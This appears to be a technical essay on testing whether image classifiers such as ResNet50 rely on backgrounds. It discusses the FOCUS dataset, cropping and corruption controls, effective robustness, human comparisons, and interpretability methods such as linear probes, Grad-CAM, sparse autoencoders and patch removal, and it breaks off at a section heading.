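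The heading of the published table that divides the 2022 images into parts lists 23,902 images, but the parts add up to 20,813, which is 3,089 fewer. Images with nothing uncommon make up 68% of the smaller total and 59% of the larger one. An average recomputed from the parts should use the sizes of the parts themselves, not the total in the heading.

There appear to be no published results on FOCUS for models newer than those in the 2022 version, so the gaps of 21.6 to 29.8 points describe models from 2022 or earlier. Testing a current model the same way would require little more than downloading the images, settling on a mapping and counting the correct answers in each part. A search for FOCUS is likely to turn up an unrelated dataset of the same name, which Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2025) use to test how models that handle images and text interpret ambiguous statements.

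## Ruling out other causes of the drop

A gap of 20 or 30 points does not by itself show that a network relies on the background, because objects in uncommon settings usually look different too. *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a form on which an annotator compared an ImageNet photograph of a cow in the water at a beach with three typical images of the same class. The annotator ticked "background" and five other differences: the cow's pose, colour and small size, the part of it missing from the picture, and an object blocking it. If a network misclassifies this photograph, any of the six could be the reason. The image might also be dark or foggy, or have the wrong label.

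Testers can control for each of these, although most of the controls change more than one thing at a time.

### Cropping to the object

If a network fails because the object is small or surrounded by clutter, it should do better when the photograph is cropped to the object. Borji (2021) tested this in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* using ObjectNet, a set of photographs that workers took of household objects in randomly assigned rooms. He drew boxes around the labelled objects in 18,574 photographs, covering the 113 kinds of object that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, and ran six networks on the contents of the boxes.

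Accuracy on the cropped boxes was about 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had published for whole photographs, but the two results came from different code. When Borji ran his own code on both the whole photographs and the boxes, the gain was 20 to 30 points, which is the better estimate of the effect of cropping. For bananas, accuracy rose from 26.88% to 70.3%. His accuracies on whole photographs were lower than the published ones, possibly because he did not average predictions over altered copies of each image. Borji still found that accuracy was far below that on ImageNet, and he thinks adding 25 points to the best published result would not close the gap.

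These gains do not measure reliance on the background, because cropping also enlarges the object, as it did with the wildlife photographs, and removes other objects. Borji emphasises the other objects. ImageNet photographs mostly show one object, while ObjectNet photographs often show several, and a network that names the wrong one has still recognised an object in the photograph.

Li, Li and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of enlargement separately in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*. They used ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that a ResNet50 misclassified. Ten volunteers cropped 7,373 of these photographs to the object.

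| Network | Whole photograph | Cropped to the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.00% | 25.17% |
| ResNeXt101 | 5.85% | 34.80% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | 49.29% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp training | 44.73% | 59.63% |

They then sorted the crops by size and gave each one to ResNet50 at roughly the size the object had in the whole photograph. Accuracy was 16.94%. They attribute about two-thirds of ResNet50's gain to removing the surroundings and the other 8 percentage points to enlargement. Size mattered most for small objects. Among 868 photographs in which the object was about 14 to 28 pixels across, doubling the size of the crop raised accuracy from 7.60% to 27.53%.

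ResNet50's gain is weaker evidence than the gains of 11 to 29 points for the other networks. ResNet50 started at zero because of how the images were chosen, so almost any change to them would have raised its score. Networks tend to make the same mistakes, so the selection probably inflates the other gains too. Borji (2023), in *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)*, independently cropped 393 ImageNet-A photographs and found higher accuracy in all 11 classes he used, despite the low resolution of the crops.

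To explain an accuracy gap, the tester has to crop the photographs from both common and uncommon settings to the object and see whether the gap shrinks. If cropping adds 15 points in both settings, clutter and small object size lower accuracy equally in both and explain none of the gap. If the gap shrinks, the cause could be either the background or smaller objects in the uncommon settings. The tester can separate the two by comparing only photographs in which the object fills a similar share of the frame. For FOCUS, someone would first have to draw boxes around the objects, because the workers who labelled it recorded only the settings.

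### Lost detail or missing context

Darkness and fog hide the object as well as its surroundings. To measure how much of a drop at night or in bad weather comes from lost detail, the tester can darken or add fog to photographs taken in common settings. The object, its pose and its location stay the same, so any drop comes from the poorer picture. ResNet50, for example, lost 10.6 points at night on FOCUS. If it lost 8 points on darkened copies, the remaining 2.6 or so would come from missing context and everything else that differs at night.

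A variation is to fog only the background. The object loses no detail, so a drop suggests that the network was using background details that the fog hides, unless the fog itself pushes the network towards another label.

ImageNet-C supplies ready-made weather for such tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made it by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five levels of severity. Four of the corruptions imitate weather or daylight: snow, frost, fog and brightness. The fog comes from an algorithm that draws random cloud-like patterns, and every photograph gets its own cloud. They score a network *f* on corruption *c* by its errors relative to those of AlexNet, a much older network:

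corruption error = (sum of *f*'s error rates over the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates over the same five).

ResNet50's error rate was 66% of AlexNet's for fog, 78% for snow, 75% for frost and 57% for brightness. On clean photographs, ResNet50's error rate is 23.9% and AlexNet's is 43.5%, a ratio of 55%. Changes in brightness therefore hardly affect ResNet50's lead over AlexNet, while fog and snow reduce it. The plain error rates at each severity are more useful than these ratios for explaining an accuracy gap, because subtracting the clean error rate from them gives the drop in accuracy.

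ImageNet-C adds synthetic weather to finished photographs. Real fog thickens with distance, so it hides a far-off hillside more than the cow in front of it, but ImageNet-C's fog does not vary with distance. Its snow falls in front of the scene but does not settle on roofs or roads. Real bad weather also brings headlights, puddles and umbrellas. Their absence helps this control, because they are part of the context. However, ImageNet-C's fog may be thicker or thinner than the fog in the test photographs, so the tester should pick the severity that matches their contrast. None of the 15 corruptions simulates night. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that Gaussian noise, a random speckle, can appear in low light, so the tester could roughly imitate night by lowering the brightness and adding some noise.

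Lost detail and clutter also interact. Borji applied 14 of these corruptions to 1,130 ObjectNet photographs and tested three networks. At every severity, all three withstood the corruptions better on the cropped object than on the whole scene. How much fog lowers accuracy therefore depends on how large the object is in the image, so the tester should compare fogged and real photographs with objects of similar size.

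### Pose, hidden parts and wrong labels

A photograph can't be edited to give a cow a different pose, so this control depends on annotation. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues had trained annotators fill in the form for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and 12,000 training images, with sixteen possible differences to tick. Annotators ticked pose and background for around 80% of the validation images. To find the main difference, the researchers compared each annotator's written explanation with the boxes ticked and kept the closest match. They then computed

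error ratio = (1 − accuracy on images with the factor) / (1 − accuracy on all images).

A ratio of 1 means a model makes errors on images with that factor at its usual rate. A Vision Transformer with 84% accuracy had ratios between 2.02 and 2.11 for texture, partly hidden objects and unusual subtypes of a class, so it got about a third of such images wrong, compared with 16% overall. The same factors had the highest ratios across more than 2,200 models. Models did comparatively well on images that differed mainly in pose or background.

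The ratio for background does not show that backgrounds are harmless. The annotators recorded whether a background differed from those in three "typical" photographs, which were the ones that a ResNet50 classified correctly with the highest confidence. A cow in an unfamiliar but ordinary field therefore counts as a change of background. The ratio averages over many such harmless changes, so it is weak evidence about how classifiers handle a cow on a beach.

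The form is more useful here than the averages. A tester could have people fill it in for a sample of FOCUS photographs, then compare settings among photographs with the same ticks for pose and hidden parts. Alternatively, the tester could add the ticks as extra terms in the regression for time, weather and location.

Wrong labels need a separate check. Using corrected labels from earlier work, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that the original ImageNet labels were least accurate for the same factors on which the best networks were least accurate. Part of the networks' apparent weakness may therefore come from wrong labels. While cropping ImageNet-A images, Li and colleagues' volunteers found a photograph labeled "ambulance" with no ambulance in it and "cucumber" slices that were actually eyeshades.

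A small difference in label quality can create a gap in measured accuracy. Suppose that a network gets 70% of correctly labelled photographs right in any setting, and that 1% of labels are wrong in common settings and 5% in uncommon ones. If the network is marked wrong on every mislabelled photograph, its measured accuracy is 69.3% in common settings and 66.5% in uncommon ones, a gap of 2.8 points caused entirely by the labels. The remedy is to have people check labels in both groups without seeing the network's answers. Checking only the network's errors would raise its score and miss cases where its wrong answer matches a wrong label.

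### Effective robustness

Better networks tend to be better in every setting, so accuracy in uncommon settings partly reflects general skill. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced a way to allow for this. They plot many networks on a chart, with accuracy on the standard test images along the bottom and accuracy on the shifted images up the side. They then fit a line through the networks that had no special training for robustness. A network's effective robustness is its height above the line:

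ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*)),

where acc₁ and acc₂ are the two accuracies of network *f*, and β gives the accuracy that the line predicts. They fit the line to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which suits accuracies because these can't go below 0% or above 100%.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the fitted trend for common and uncommon settings is

log-odds(uncommon) = log-odds(common) − 0.9.

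A network with 80% accuracy in common settings has log-odds of ln 4 = 1.386. Subtracting 0.9 leaves 0.486, which corresponds to an expected accuracy of 61.9% in uncommon settings.

| Network | Common | Expected, uncommon | Measured, uncommon | Accuracy gap | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 37.9% | 37.9% | 22.1 points | 0 |
| B | 80% | 61.9% | 66.0% | 14.0 points | +4.1 points |
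| C | 90% | 78.5% | 78.0% | 12.0 points | −0.5 points |

Network C has the smallest gap, but its ordinary accuracy fully explains that. Network B does better in uncommon settings than we would expect from its ordinary accuracy.

Positive effective robustness isn't enough to recommend a training method, because the method may have lowered accuracy on both the standard and the shifted images. Taori and colleagues therefore also compute relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted images compared with the same network trained without the method. On one set of video frames, networks trained to resist tiny malicious changes to pixels had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. For the ResNet50s among them, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, so on average they were less accurate on these frames than an ordinarily trained ResNet50.

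Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks, 78 of them with standard training. The line fitted almost perfectly for ImageNetV2, which repeats ImageNet's original collection process (r² of 1.00), and very well for ObjectNet (0.95). Few networks rose above the line. The main exceptions were trained on far more data, and even the best of these reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Resistance to synthetic corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24), which is another reason not to substitute images with synthetic fog for photographs of real fog.

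In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the work to more than 3,000 trained models. Changing a network's size, its training time or the number of training images moved it along the line but not off it. The fit was close for satellite images from later years (R² of 0.984) and for small images with synthetic fog (0.990). For wildlife cameras at unseen sites, R² was 0.881 among networks pretrained on ImageNet but only 0.536 among networks trained from scratch, and the two groups followed different lines. A network's effective robustness therefore depends on which other networks the tester used to draw the line. Kattakinda and Feizi tested only a handful of models on FOCUS, too few to draw a line with confidence.

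### Where the trend breaks

Miller and colleagues found exceptions to the trend. Networks with 95% accuracy on breast-cancer tissue slides from the training hospitals scored between about 50%, which is chance, and 95% on slides from a new hospital. The trend was also weaker for images with Gaussian noise. Taori and colleagues showed that the trend is not linear on ImageNet-A. Networks weaker than the ResNet50 used to select its images score close to chance, while stronger networks gain at least 8 points on ImageNet-A for each extra point on ImageNet. Selecting data by a model's errors could distort the trend for CounterAnimal in a similar way.

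Errors in the training labels can reverse the slope. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), networks learned to read digits whose colour usually matched the label. When some training labels were wrong and the networks fitted every label, including the wrong ones, networks with higher accuracy on the training distribution had lower accuracy on the shifted one. The usual upward trend returned when the labels were clean or training was stopped early.

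*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that pooling test images can hide cases where networks that exploit spurious correlations score higher on ordinary images and lower on shifted ones. Many researchers had taken the upward trend as a sign that such correlations rarely matter in practice. For one test, the team trained 2,980 networks on wildlife photographs from three camera sites in Beery, Van Horn and Perona's study, and recorded which photographs from a fourth site each network got right. They then searched for the subset of those photographs on which accuracy fell most consistently as accuracy at the training sites rose, and checked the result on networks left out of the search.

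The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.89 across all the photographs from the fourth site, but −0.77 on a subset of about 1,000 of them (16%). Other collections also contained subsets with a correlation below −0.3, ranging in size from 6% of a set of sketches to 77% of a set of chest X-rays. Random subsets kept the positive trend. The correlation was near zero on the photographs that networks most often misclassified, so image difficulty alone does not explain the reversal.

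This is strong evidence that an upward trend does not rule out harmful shortcuts, but much weaker evidence about backgrounds. The search was designed to find a reversal, and the left-out networks were tested on the same photographs, so the percentages don't predict how often new photographs would behave this way. The wildlife subset includes half-hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, which may be hard to classify because they lack detail. Salaudeen and colleagues write that the trend "is often" a product of pooling in their preprint, but "can be" in the abstract published at NeurIPS. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) go further and question whether a benchmark that shows the trend is a suitable test for spurious correlations at all.

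Effective robustness is a good control for general skill, but it can't identify the cause of a network's advantage, which may come from recognising small objects better rather than from ignoring backgrounds such as grass. Testers should plot the results for each kind of setting separately before pooling them.

### Comparing networks with people

Some photographs are hard for any viewer. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) introduces a "confusion score", computed for each image from the probabilities that a model assigns to the classes. Shifted test sets contained more images with high scores, and the study identifies this as a major source of their lower accuracy. But an uncommon setting, such as sea behind an object that is not a ship, can itself raise the score. Comparing only images with equal scores would then remove part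 of the effect the tester wants to measure. People can provide a measure of difficulty that does not depend on a network.

Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *When Pigs Fly*, compared the two using simulated homes. They rendered 15,773 images of objects from 36 classes in seven apartments with five rooms each, and varied the context in controlled ways:

- normal context, with the object in its usual place (2,309 images)
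- no context, with grey or random noise around the object (2,309)
- gravity, with the object floating 25 cm above its support (2,934)
- co-occurrence, with the object somewhere unlikely, such as a microwave in a bathroom (1,453)
- gravity and co-occurrence together (910)
- size, with the object two, three or four times as large as normal (5,858)

They recruited 400 people per experiment on Mechanical Turk, for about 67,000 trials. In each trial, a box marked where the object would appear, then the image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the person typed one word. An answer counted as correct if it matched one given by other people who had unlimited time to view the object in its normal context.

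People recognized objects more accurately with normal context than with none, especially when the objects were small. Every violation of normal context lowered their accuracy. They did worse with enlarged objects than in the normal scene, even though the larger size should have made the objects easier to see. When a small object was both floating and in an unlikely place, they did much worse than with no context at all. A misleading setting therefore harms human recognition too, at least at a glance.

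Bomatter and colleagues also built a network, CRTNet, that processes the object and its surroundings separately and then combines them. Across 12 conditions (six contexts and two object sizes), its accuracy correlated at 0.89 with people's, against 0.66 for a network that was given little more than the object. But a version of CRTNet that based its answer on the object alone also reached 0.89, so a high correlation doesn't show that a network uses context as people do.

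An earlier set of photographs with pasted objects allows a more direct comparison. These are the accuracies for the largest objects:

| Viewer | Original scene | Pasted into a fitting scene | Pasted into an unfitting scene | Drop between pasted scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.7% | 70.7% | 59.0% | 11.7 points |
| CRTNet | 92.9% | 87.7% | 66.4% | 21.3 points |
| DenseNet, given the cropped object | 74.9% | 67.2% | 63.5% | 3.7 points |

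CRTNet's drop was 9.6 points larger than the human drop. The published standard errors give a 95% interval of about 8 points either way, so CRTNet probably depends on the scene more than people do, but the size of the difference is uncertain. For the smallest objects, human accuracy fell from 56.0% in the original scene to 18.8% when the object was pasted into a fitting one, so pasting alone can lower accuracy substantially.

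Bomatter and colleagues consider a completely fair comparison between people and classifiers close to impossible, because people have decades of visual experience. Their drops in accuracy are more comparable than the accuracies themselves. When people see a photograph only briefly, they rely on context, so their drop includes some of the effect that the tester is looking for. When people have unlimited time, a drop suggests that the photograph lacks the necessary detail or has a wrong label.

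In Li and colleagues' study, two trained people scored 79.5% and 76.7% on 600 tightly framed ImageNet-A photographs. At least one of them recognised the object in 92% of the photographs. The best network tested scored 49.57% on the full set of 3,286 photographs from which the 600 came. Most of its errors were therefore on objects that a person could identify, even with little background to mislead the network.

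### Choosing a control

If the drop remains after the controls below, the most likely remaining explanation is that the classifier relies on the background. Composites of the same object against different backgrounds can test this directly.

| Possible cause | Control | If this cause explains the gap | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects | Compare photographs with objects of similar size | The gap shrinks | The gap stays about the same |
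| Clutter | Crop both groups to the object, with sizes matched | The gap shrinks, though removing a misleading background would also shrink it | The gap remains in the crops |
| Darkness or bad weather | Darken or fog photographs from common settings to match | Accuracy falls about as far as in real night or fog | Accuracy falls less, leaving context or other differences |
| Pose or hidden parts | Annotate both groups and compare photographs with the same ticks | The gap shrinks | The gap stays about the same |
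| Wrong object labels | Recheck labels in both groups without seeing the network's answers | The gap shrinks after correction | The gap stays about the same |
| General skill, when comparing networks | Measure each network's distance from the trend | The networks lie on the trend despite different gaps | A network lies clearly above or below it |
| Intrinsic difficulty | Show both groups to people with unlimited time | People's accuracy falls about as far as the network's | People's accuracy hardly falls |

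## Reading the setting from the network's deep features

A network can rely on the background only if information about it reaches the output layer. In ResNet50, that layer receives only 2,048 deep features, so a tester can check those features for information about snow, grass or water. Kattakinda and Feizi did this in the 2021 version of FOCUS but left the analysis out of the 2022 version.

### Training a probe to find a location

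A linear probe is a simple linear classifier that a tester trains on deep features to find out what information they contain. To check for snow behind cars, the tester runs the finished network on photographs of cars, leaves its weights unchanged, and records the deep features z₁ to z₂₀₄₈ of each photograph. The probe computes

score = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + v₂₀₄₈z₂₀₄₈ + c

and answers "snow" if the score is positive. Training adjusts only the weights v and the constant c.

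Kattakinda and Feizi trained a separate probe for each pair of class and location, using equal numbers of photographs with and without the location, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Without this balance, a probe that always predicted "no snow" for cars would be right more than 90% of the time, because fewer than one in ten car photographs in the 2022 version contain snow.

Some pairs had only 3 or 8 photographs, too few to support a conclusion. Among the others, accuracy ranged from 58.7% for streets in photographs of ships to 96.4% for indoor scenes in photographs of planes. The figure for planes is strong evidence that the deep features distinguish indoor photographs of planes from outdoor ones. The figure for ships may be no better than guessing. The 2022 version has 103 photographs of ships with a street in view. If the 2021 version had about as many, and 30% of a balanced set was held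 back for testing, the interval around 58.7% would be about 12 points either way.

Only accuracy on photographs not used in training is evidence that the features encode the setting, because a probe with 2,049 parameters can almost always separate 2,000 training photographs perfectly, even if the two labels are assigned at random.

A probe's high accuracy on new photographs can also be weak evidence of what the network learned. Klindt (2026) points out in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that any sufficiently rich set of features allows a linear readout, including features from a random network. He tested six pretrained vision transformers, a newer type of image network, on generated images whose contents he controlled. Pretraining had added structure beyond what a random network provides, but the features fell well short of giving each property of the scene its own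 direction. Training the same probes on an untrained ResNet50 would be a useful control for FOCUS. If those probes identified "indoors" with 90% accuracy, the trained network's 96.4% would reveal little about what it had learned.

A network can hardly predict ImageNet place labels such as "seashore" without detecting water, so registering the location is not a fault.

### Why each probe covers a single class

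A probe for water trained on ships and planes together could succeed by recognising ships, because water appears in 89% of the 2021 ship photographs but only 18% of the plane photographs. Even if the tester balanced the combined photographs so that half contained water, a probe that predicted water for every ship and no water for every plane would be right about 86% of the time. Restricting the probe to planes prevents this, because the class is the same in every photograph.

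It doesn't remove differences between planes. A plane on water usually has floats, and a plane in a hangar is parked, often close to the camera and with its wheels visible. The probe for indoor scenes could therefore have reached 96.4% partly by using how the planes look.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, uses "weak decodability" for a probe that works on new inputs like its training examples, and "strong decodability" for one that still works, without retraining, after the experimenter alters the relevant part of the input. The FOCUS probes establish the weak form. A better test would check for the strong form by pasting the same planes into hangars and onto runways and seeing whether the probe's answers follow the background.

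### Comparing the probe with the label weights

The output layer has its own list of 2,048 weights and a constant for each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Kattakinda and Feizi compared these lists with the weights of their probes, to see whether the direction that indicates a location also raises the score of some label. They measured similarity by the cosine,

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖),

where v · w is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The cosine is 1 for lists that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Each list had 2,049 entries because they included the constant.

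For snow behind cars, the closest of the 1,000 labels was "snowplow", with a cosine of 0.35. For water behind planes, it was "sandbar", at 0.30. Photographs of snowplows usually contain snow and photographs of sandbars contain water, so it makes sense that the network gave those labels positive weights on snow and water features. The same weights could make the network more likely to label a car in snow "snowplow".

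Cosines of 0.3 are large for 2,049 dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, which here is about 0.02. The largest of 1,000 such cosines would average about 0.07, and the reported values are four to five times that.

This baseline is too easy to beat, because real features are not independent. ResNet50's deep features are never negative, and many of them rise and fall together. Training also tends to place the label weights and the probe weights along a limited number of shared patterns, so unrelated lists of weights can overlap a good deal. If the weights effectively varied in only 100 dimensions, a number chosen purely for illustration, a typical cosine would be about 0.1 and the best of 1,000 would be about 0.32. The match between water and "sandbar" would then be unremarkable, and the one between snow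 and "snowplow" would be only slightly better than chance.

For a fairer baseline, the tester shuffles the "snow" and "no snow" labels among the car photographs, retrains the probe, and records its highest cosine with any ImageNet label. Repeating this a few hundred times gives the range of highest cosines to expect when the probe is trained on ResNet50's actual features but the labels carry no information about snow.

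I find that the names of the matching labels carry more weight than the size of the cosines.

If ten of the 1,000 labels were related to snow, a probe unrelated to snow would match one of them only about 1% of the time. But with dozens of class-location pairs, one such match could easily arise by chance, so the whole set of pairs is better evidence than any two examples.

Even a large cosine does not measure how much the location affects a label's score. Suppose a network has two features, where the first equals snow plus brightness and the second equals brightness alone. The best probe for snow subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). A label with weights (0, −1) has a cosine of 0.71 with this probe, but adding snow at a fixed brightness does not change its score. Snow does raise the score of a label with weights (1, 1), whose cosine with the probe is zero.

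The tester can avoid this problem by skipping the probe's weights. Let Δ be the average deep features of cars with snow minus the average for cars without it. The difference between two labels' scores then changes on average by

(w<sub>snowplow</sub> − w<sub>car</sub>) · Δ,

where w<sub>car</sub> belongs to one of ImageNet's car labels. This difference in scores is also the log-odds between the two labels, so a change of 2 would multiply the odds of "snowplow" by about 7.4. The calculation is exact for the output layer, though Δ still includes any other differences between the two groups, such as snow on the cars themselves.

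Evidence from language models supports this caution about comparing weights. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that detects whether a model treats a statement as true. The features most aligned with the probe were often not the ones that drove the model's behaviour. Removing features chosen for both their alignment and how active they were flipped the behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as removing features chosen for alignment alone.

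### What a heat map adds

A probe gives one answer for the whole photograph. Grad-CAM, a common way of drawing heat maps, estimates which regions raise the score of a chosen label. Just before it computes the deep features, ResNet50 holds 2,048 channels, each with a value for every cell of a coarse grid, 7 by 7 for a standard input. Each deep feature is the average of one channel over the grid. Grad-CAM weights every channel by how strongly the label's score responds to it, adds up the weighted channels in each cell, and sets negative totals to zero. For ResNet50, this amounts to

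heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)),

up to a constant factor, where Aₖ(i, j) is the value of channel k in cell (i, j) and wₖ is the label's weight on deep feature k. Before the negative totals disappear, the average over the 49 cells equals the label's score minus its constant. The map therefore divides the score exactly among the cells, but a cell's values can depend on pixels far outside it. A warm cell over a cow may include information about the grass around her.

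The 2022 version of FOCUS shows maps for three photographs that ResNet50 misclassified. The network labelled a scene in open water "seashore", and the map highlights the water. In an indoor scene, it predicted "dishwasher" from a bowl and a drawer's handles. It labelled a cat in water "brown bear", and the map covers the cat's wet, brown fur but not its head.

Kattakinda and Feizi drew each map for the label that the network predicted. A map for "seashore" should highlight water, which is a reasonable sign of a seashore, so this map does not establish that the network overlooked the object. A second map, for the correct label, would help show whether the network had found the object but given it too little weight. The network failed differently on the cat, whose fur is a core feature but looks like a bear's because of the water.

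The 2021 version has a similar case involving a seaplane's floats. They are part of the plane, but they look like the hulls of small boats and nearly always appear with water. If they cause an error, cropping out the water would not fix it. In another 2021 case, a warship at night, no region highlighted on any such map can represent the darkness, because it covers the whole frame and changes how both the ship and the sea look.

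Researchers also disagree about how far to trust heat maps in general. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 test by Adebayo and colleagues, in which some methods produced plausible maps even for networks with random weights. Grad-CAM passed that test, but Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper-looking variant that the 2022 version of FOCUS shows beside it, failed.

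### Finding features without a list of settings

The FOCUS probes can detect only the eight locations that the workers labelled. A network might instead depend on fences, watermarks or the colour of the light, and nobody would train a probe for those without already suspecting that the network used them.

In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020), Singla, Nushi and colleagues start from the network's mistakes. They take features from a separate ResNet50 trained to resist tiny malicious changes to pixels, because people find the features of such networks easier to interpret. For each image, they record these features and whether the network under test was right. They then fit a decision tree to find feature thresholds that separate groups of images with many errors from groups with few. People name the features the tree uses by looking at the images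 in which each feature is strongest.

For monasteries, the error rate rose from 38.6% to 63.5% when a feature for greenery was weak. For "maillot", a kind of swimsuit, it rose from 65.9% to 75.6% when a feature for water was strong. The swimsuit rate probably starts high mainly because ImageNet has two nearly identical maillot labels. Singla and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational. Monasteries without greenery may be in cities, where they look more like other churches. The features also come from a different network than the one that made the errors. The method is therefore useful for choosing what to test, including the absence of a usual background, which is easy to leave out of a list of uncommon settings.

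More recent methods search inside the network under test. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a list of features as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. Theirs had 30,000 components for CLIP's final image features, with at most 64 active in any image. Ideally, each component stands for one recognisable thing. They then estimated how much component *j* contributes to the match *y* between an image and a label name:

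Rⱼ = y − (y with aⱼ set to zero) ≈ aⱼ × ∂y/∂aⱼ,

where aⱼ is the component's activation. The approximation needs only one backward pass through the network for all the components, instead of a separate run for each.

Dreyer and colleagues compared this estimate with Logit Lens, which is close to the cosine comparison in FOCUS. Logit Lens uses only the directions of a component and the label, and ignores how active the component is in a particular image. They removed components in order of importance as ranked by each method, and the match fell faster with their estimate than with Logit Lens. This is direct evidence from an image model that the alignment of weights is a poor guide to a component's influence.

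To find failures, the method first measures how much each component usually contributes to images of a class. It then examines images of other things that CLIP confidently assigned to that class, and flags any component whose contribution is more than three standard deviations above its usual level. For example, a component that normally contributes 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01, would be flagged above 0.05. People inspected the flagged components and found over 220 failure cases. Only some of these involve spurious visual features, while others come from ambiguous words ("crane" as a bird or a machine), compound nouns, or text printed in the image.

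They also trained a skin cancer classifier on the features of a medical version of CLIP. The automatic search suggested that one of the most influential components responded to a red hue in the background, which favoured "not melanoma". They confirmed this by adding red to the test images, which lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%.

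The search still depends on people and on other models. Most of the components were hard to interpret, and their names came from another version of CLIP, which may have introduced its own mistakes. A more encouraging result comes from *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), in which the same kind of dictionary recovered parts of animals' bodies from ecological photographs without labels for those parts.

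### Removing patches from a vision transformer

Kang and colleagues looked for influential regions of the image instead of components. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, 196 of them in the models they tested, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. Unlike ResNet50, it can run with a token missing, so they didn't have to cover the patch with a grey square, which might itself affect the answer. They removed one token at a time and recorded how far the probability of the correct label fell. They divided the largest fall outside the object's box by the largest fall inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box.

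The table gives average ratios for ImageNet photographs that all three models classified correctly. The models share a design, but one learned from labels, while DINO and MAE first learned from unlabelled images.

| Patches covered by the object's box | Trained on labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 41–80 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 81–120 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 121–160 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.57 |

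DINO depended least on patches outside the box at every object size. The higher ratios for small objects are harder to interpret, because a small box leaves more patches outside it, and the largest value in a bigger set tends to be higher. If the falls were pure noise, a box of 20 patches would give a ratio of roughly 1.4 or 1.5, and a box of 140 about 0.9.

Among correctly classified photographs, the classes with the highest ratios included space bars, pucks and ping-pong balls, which often fill no more than a patch or two. Kang and colleagues traced other high ratios to watermarks, to people beside sports equipment, and to boxes that missed part of the object. A high ratio therefore identifies photographs worth inspecting but does not prove that a feature is spurious.

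Removing one patch at a time works better for detecting a small cue, such as a watermark, than a widespread one, such as grass. If grass fills 100 patches, removing one leaves 99, and the probability may hardly change even when the network depends heavily on grass. Removing all the background patches together would reveal that dependence. The method is also harder to apply to misclassified photographs, because the scores track the correct label. A patch of water that pushes a photograph of a ship towards "seashore" may lower the probability of "ship". Removing the patch would then raise that probability, so a search for the largest fall would miss it.

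### Information that the network does not use

Removing a patch changes the network's input, so any change in the output is an effect of the removal. A probe only reads the network's features, so it can't show whether they affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows this in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the objects' patches with over 90% accuracy. Yet replacing those patches' features with features from another image no longer changed the answer, apparently because the network had already moved the count to a separate token that it uses to produce its output. In the early layers, the same replacement did change the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from the patches.

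How a tester fits the probe can add to the problem. In any finite sample, a direction that the network does not use will have a small covariance with the target by chance. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) explains how probes without a penalty on large weights can rely on such directions. For uncorrelated features, ordinary least squares sets each weight to covariance divided by variance. An unused feature with a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001 gets a weight of 10, while a useful one with a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1 gets 0.5. Adding a penalty of 0.1 to each variance changes the weights to about 0.01 and 0.45. *Pretty Linear Liars* recommends choosing the penalty by testing whether editing the resulting probe direction changes the network's output as expected, rather than by the probe's accuracy.

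ResNet50's deep features feed directly into the output layer, but much of the information in them can still have no effect on the prediction. The probabilities of the 1,000 labels depend only on the differences between their scores, and those differences depend on at most 999 independent combinations of the 2,048 deep features. The features can therefore change in at least 1,049 dimensions without affecting any label's probability. If snow behind a car changed the features only in those dimensions, a probe could detect the snow every time, but the network's prediction would be the same without it.

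## Testing whether the network uses the background features it holds

Testing whether a background feature that a probe detects also affects the prediction requires a comparison in which that feature changes and, ideally, nothing else does. Adding noise to the background pixels shows whether that part of the image affects the prediction, but the noisy image is unlike the training images. Comparing photographs with strong and weak versions of the feature keeps the images natural, but the photographs may also differ in other ways. Removing the feature inside the network is the most direct test, as long as the removal damages nothing else.

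### Choosing the regions to disturb

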